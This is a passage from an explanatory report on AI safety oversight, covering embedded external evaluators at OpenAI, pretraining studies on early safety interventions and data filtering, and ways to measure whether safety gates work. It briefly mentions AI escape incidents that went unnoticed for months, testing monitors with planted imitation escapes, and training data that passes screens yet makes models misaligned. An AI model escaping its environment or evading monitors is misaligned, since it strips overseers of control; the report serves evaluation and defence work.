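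*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, asks that evaluators embedded in AI companies have no other significant business with the company and that their payment not depend on what they find. It also calls for protection against retaliation, prompt access to the company's board, and the same access as senior staff doing similar work.

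On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining training, evaluations and internal deployment. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities within agreed limits. It will be able to sample checkpoints and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed.

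In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

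Those terms would let readers see where an assessment was limited. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. Such work may well improve OpenAI's models, but the open letter asks for something different.

Outside evaluators who use their own methods could also reduce the overlap between checks, as in the railway experiment. But an embedded assessment is a gate only if a bad finding stops the training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on development decisions.

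### Does an earlier start produce safer models?

Researchers have directly tested a related idea by changing when they first introduce safety measures in a model's training. Most of this work concerns pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large collection of text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Before training some of them, they removed documents from the training data that contained knowledge that might help someone develop a biological weapon. This filter is an early check as this report defines it, and it is unusual for AI because deleting a flagged document fixes the problem immediately.

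The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the models were substantially resistant to up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text. This was more than ten times better than existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. A company that later gives such a model web access may undo part of the benefit without retraining it.

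*Deep Ignorance* compares different methods as well as different times, so the advantage may come from the method. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested timing separately in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained much smaller models, with 124 million parameters, to avoid outputs such as offensive text and leaked personal details. Some models learned from human preferences throughout pretraining, while others trained normally and received the same treatment only near the end. The models that had it from the beginning produced less unwanted text, so preventing the behavior seems to have been easier than removing it later.

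*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on the same underlying data, with safety measures introduced at the start of pretraining, 20 percent of the way through or 60 percent of the way through. Starting earlier generally made models harder to push into unsafe behaviour without making them refuse more harmless requests. The benefit was clearest after further training on ordinary, harmless data, which often weakens safety training.

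Adding examples of good behavior early in training may also help. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues gave models with 6.9 billion parameters extra documents about AI systems that behave well. The share of test questions on which the models chose the bad option fell from 45 to 9 percent. Later training shrank the difference but did not remove it. Extra documents about badly behaved AI had the opposite effect.

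Together, these experiments give fairly good evidence that safety measures last longer when training includes them from early on. However, the models were far smaller than the leading ones, and they answered questions or produced text instead of working for hours with tools. Nobody knows whether the benefit would last through the long reinforcement learning used to train modern agents. Filters can also miss harmful data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

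### What would show that the gates work

The most direct evidence would be a fall in serious incidents per test run or per hour of internal use, counted the same way before and after the company introduced the gates. The total number of incidents would be misleading, because a company that runs more tests or searches its records more carefully will find more of them.

Such a fall would take a long time to demonstrate. Even with no incidents after its changes, Anthropic would need about 141,000 comparable runs to show with 95 percent confidence that the incident rate had dropped below its earlier level of one in 47,000. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth of that level would take about 1.4 million. Even these numbers assume that the runs are independent, but all four of Anthropic's incidents came from one partner's environments.

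A company could measure detection sooner by planting harmless imitation escapes in its training runs, without telling the people who watch the monitors, and reporting what share they caught and how long it took. It could then compare the delay with the three to seven months that Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed. METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and plans another assessment.

Neither measure shows whether early gates reduce failures after release. To find out, a company could run its normal release tests on the saved checkpoint of each model that an early gate stopped. If the release tests also found the fault, the early gate saved money and perhaps prevented harm during development, but the release tests would have protected users anyway. If they missed it, the early gate probably kept a fault from reaching users, unless later training would have removed it.

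No developer appears to have published a comparison of failure rates with and without the gates. OpenAI has disclosed its pauses, its monitoring overhead and how fast it can stop a model. Anthropic has disclosed how many incidents it found and how widely it searched. These disclosures describe only the effort and some of the failures.

OpenAI's latest proposal does not fill the gap either. At the end of November, the company called for shared rules that would require every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass agreed capability levels. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the plan does not specify the exact level that would trigger this check or what a developer would have to do to pass.
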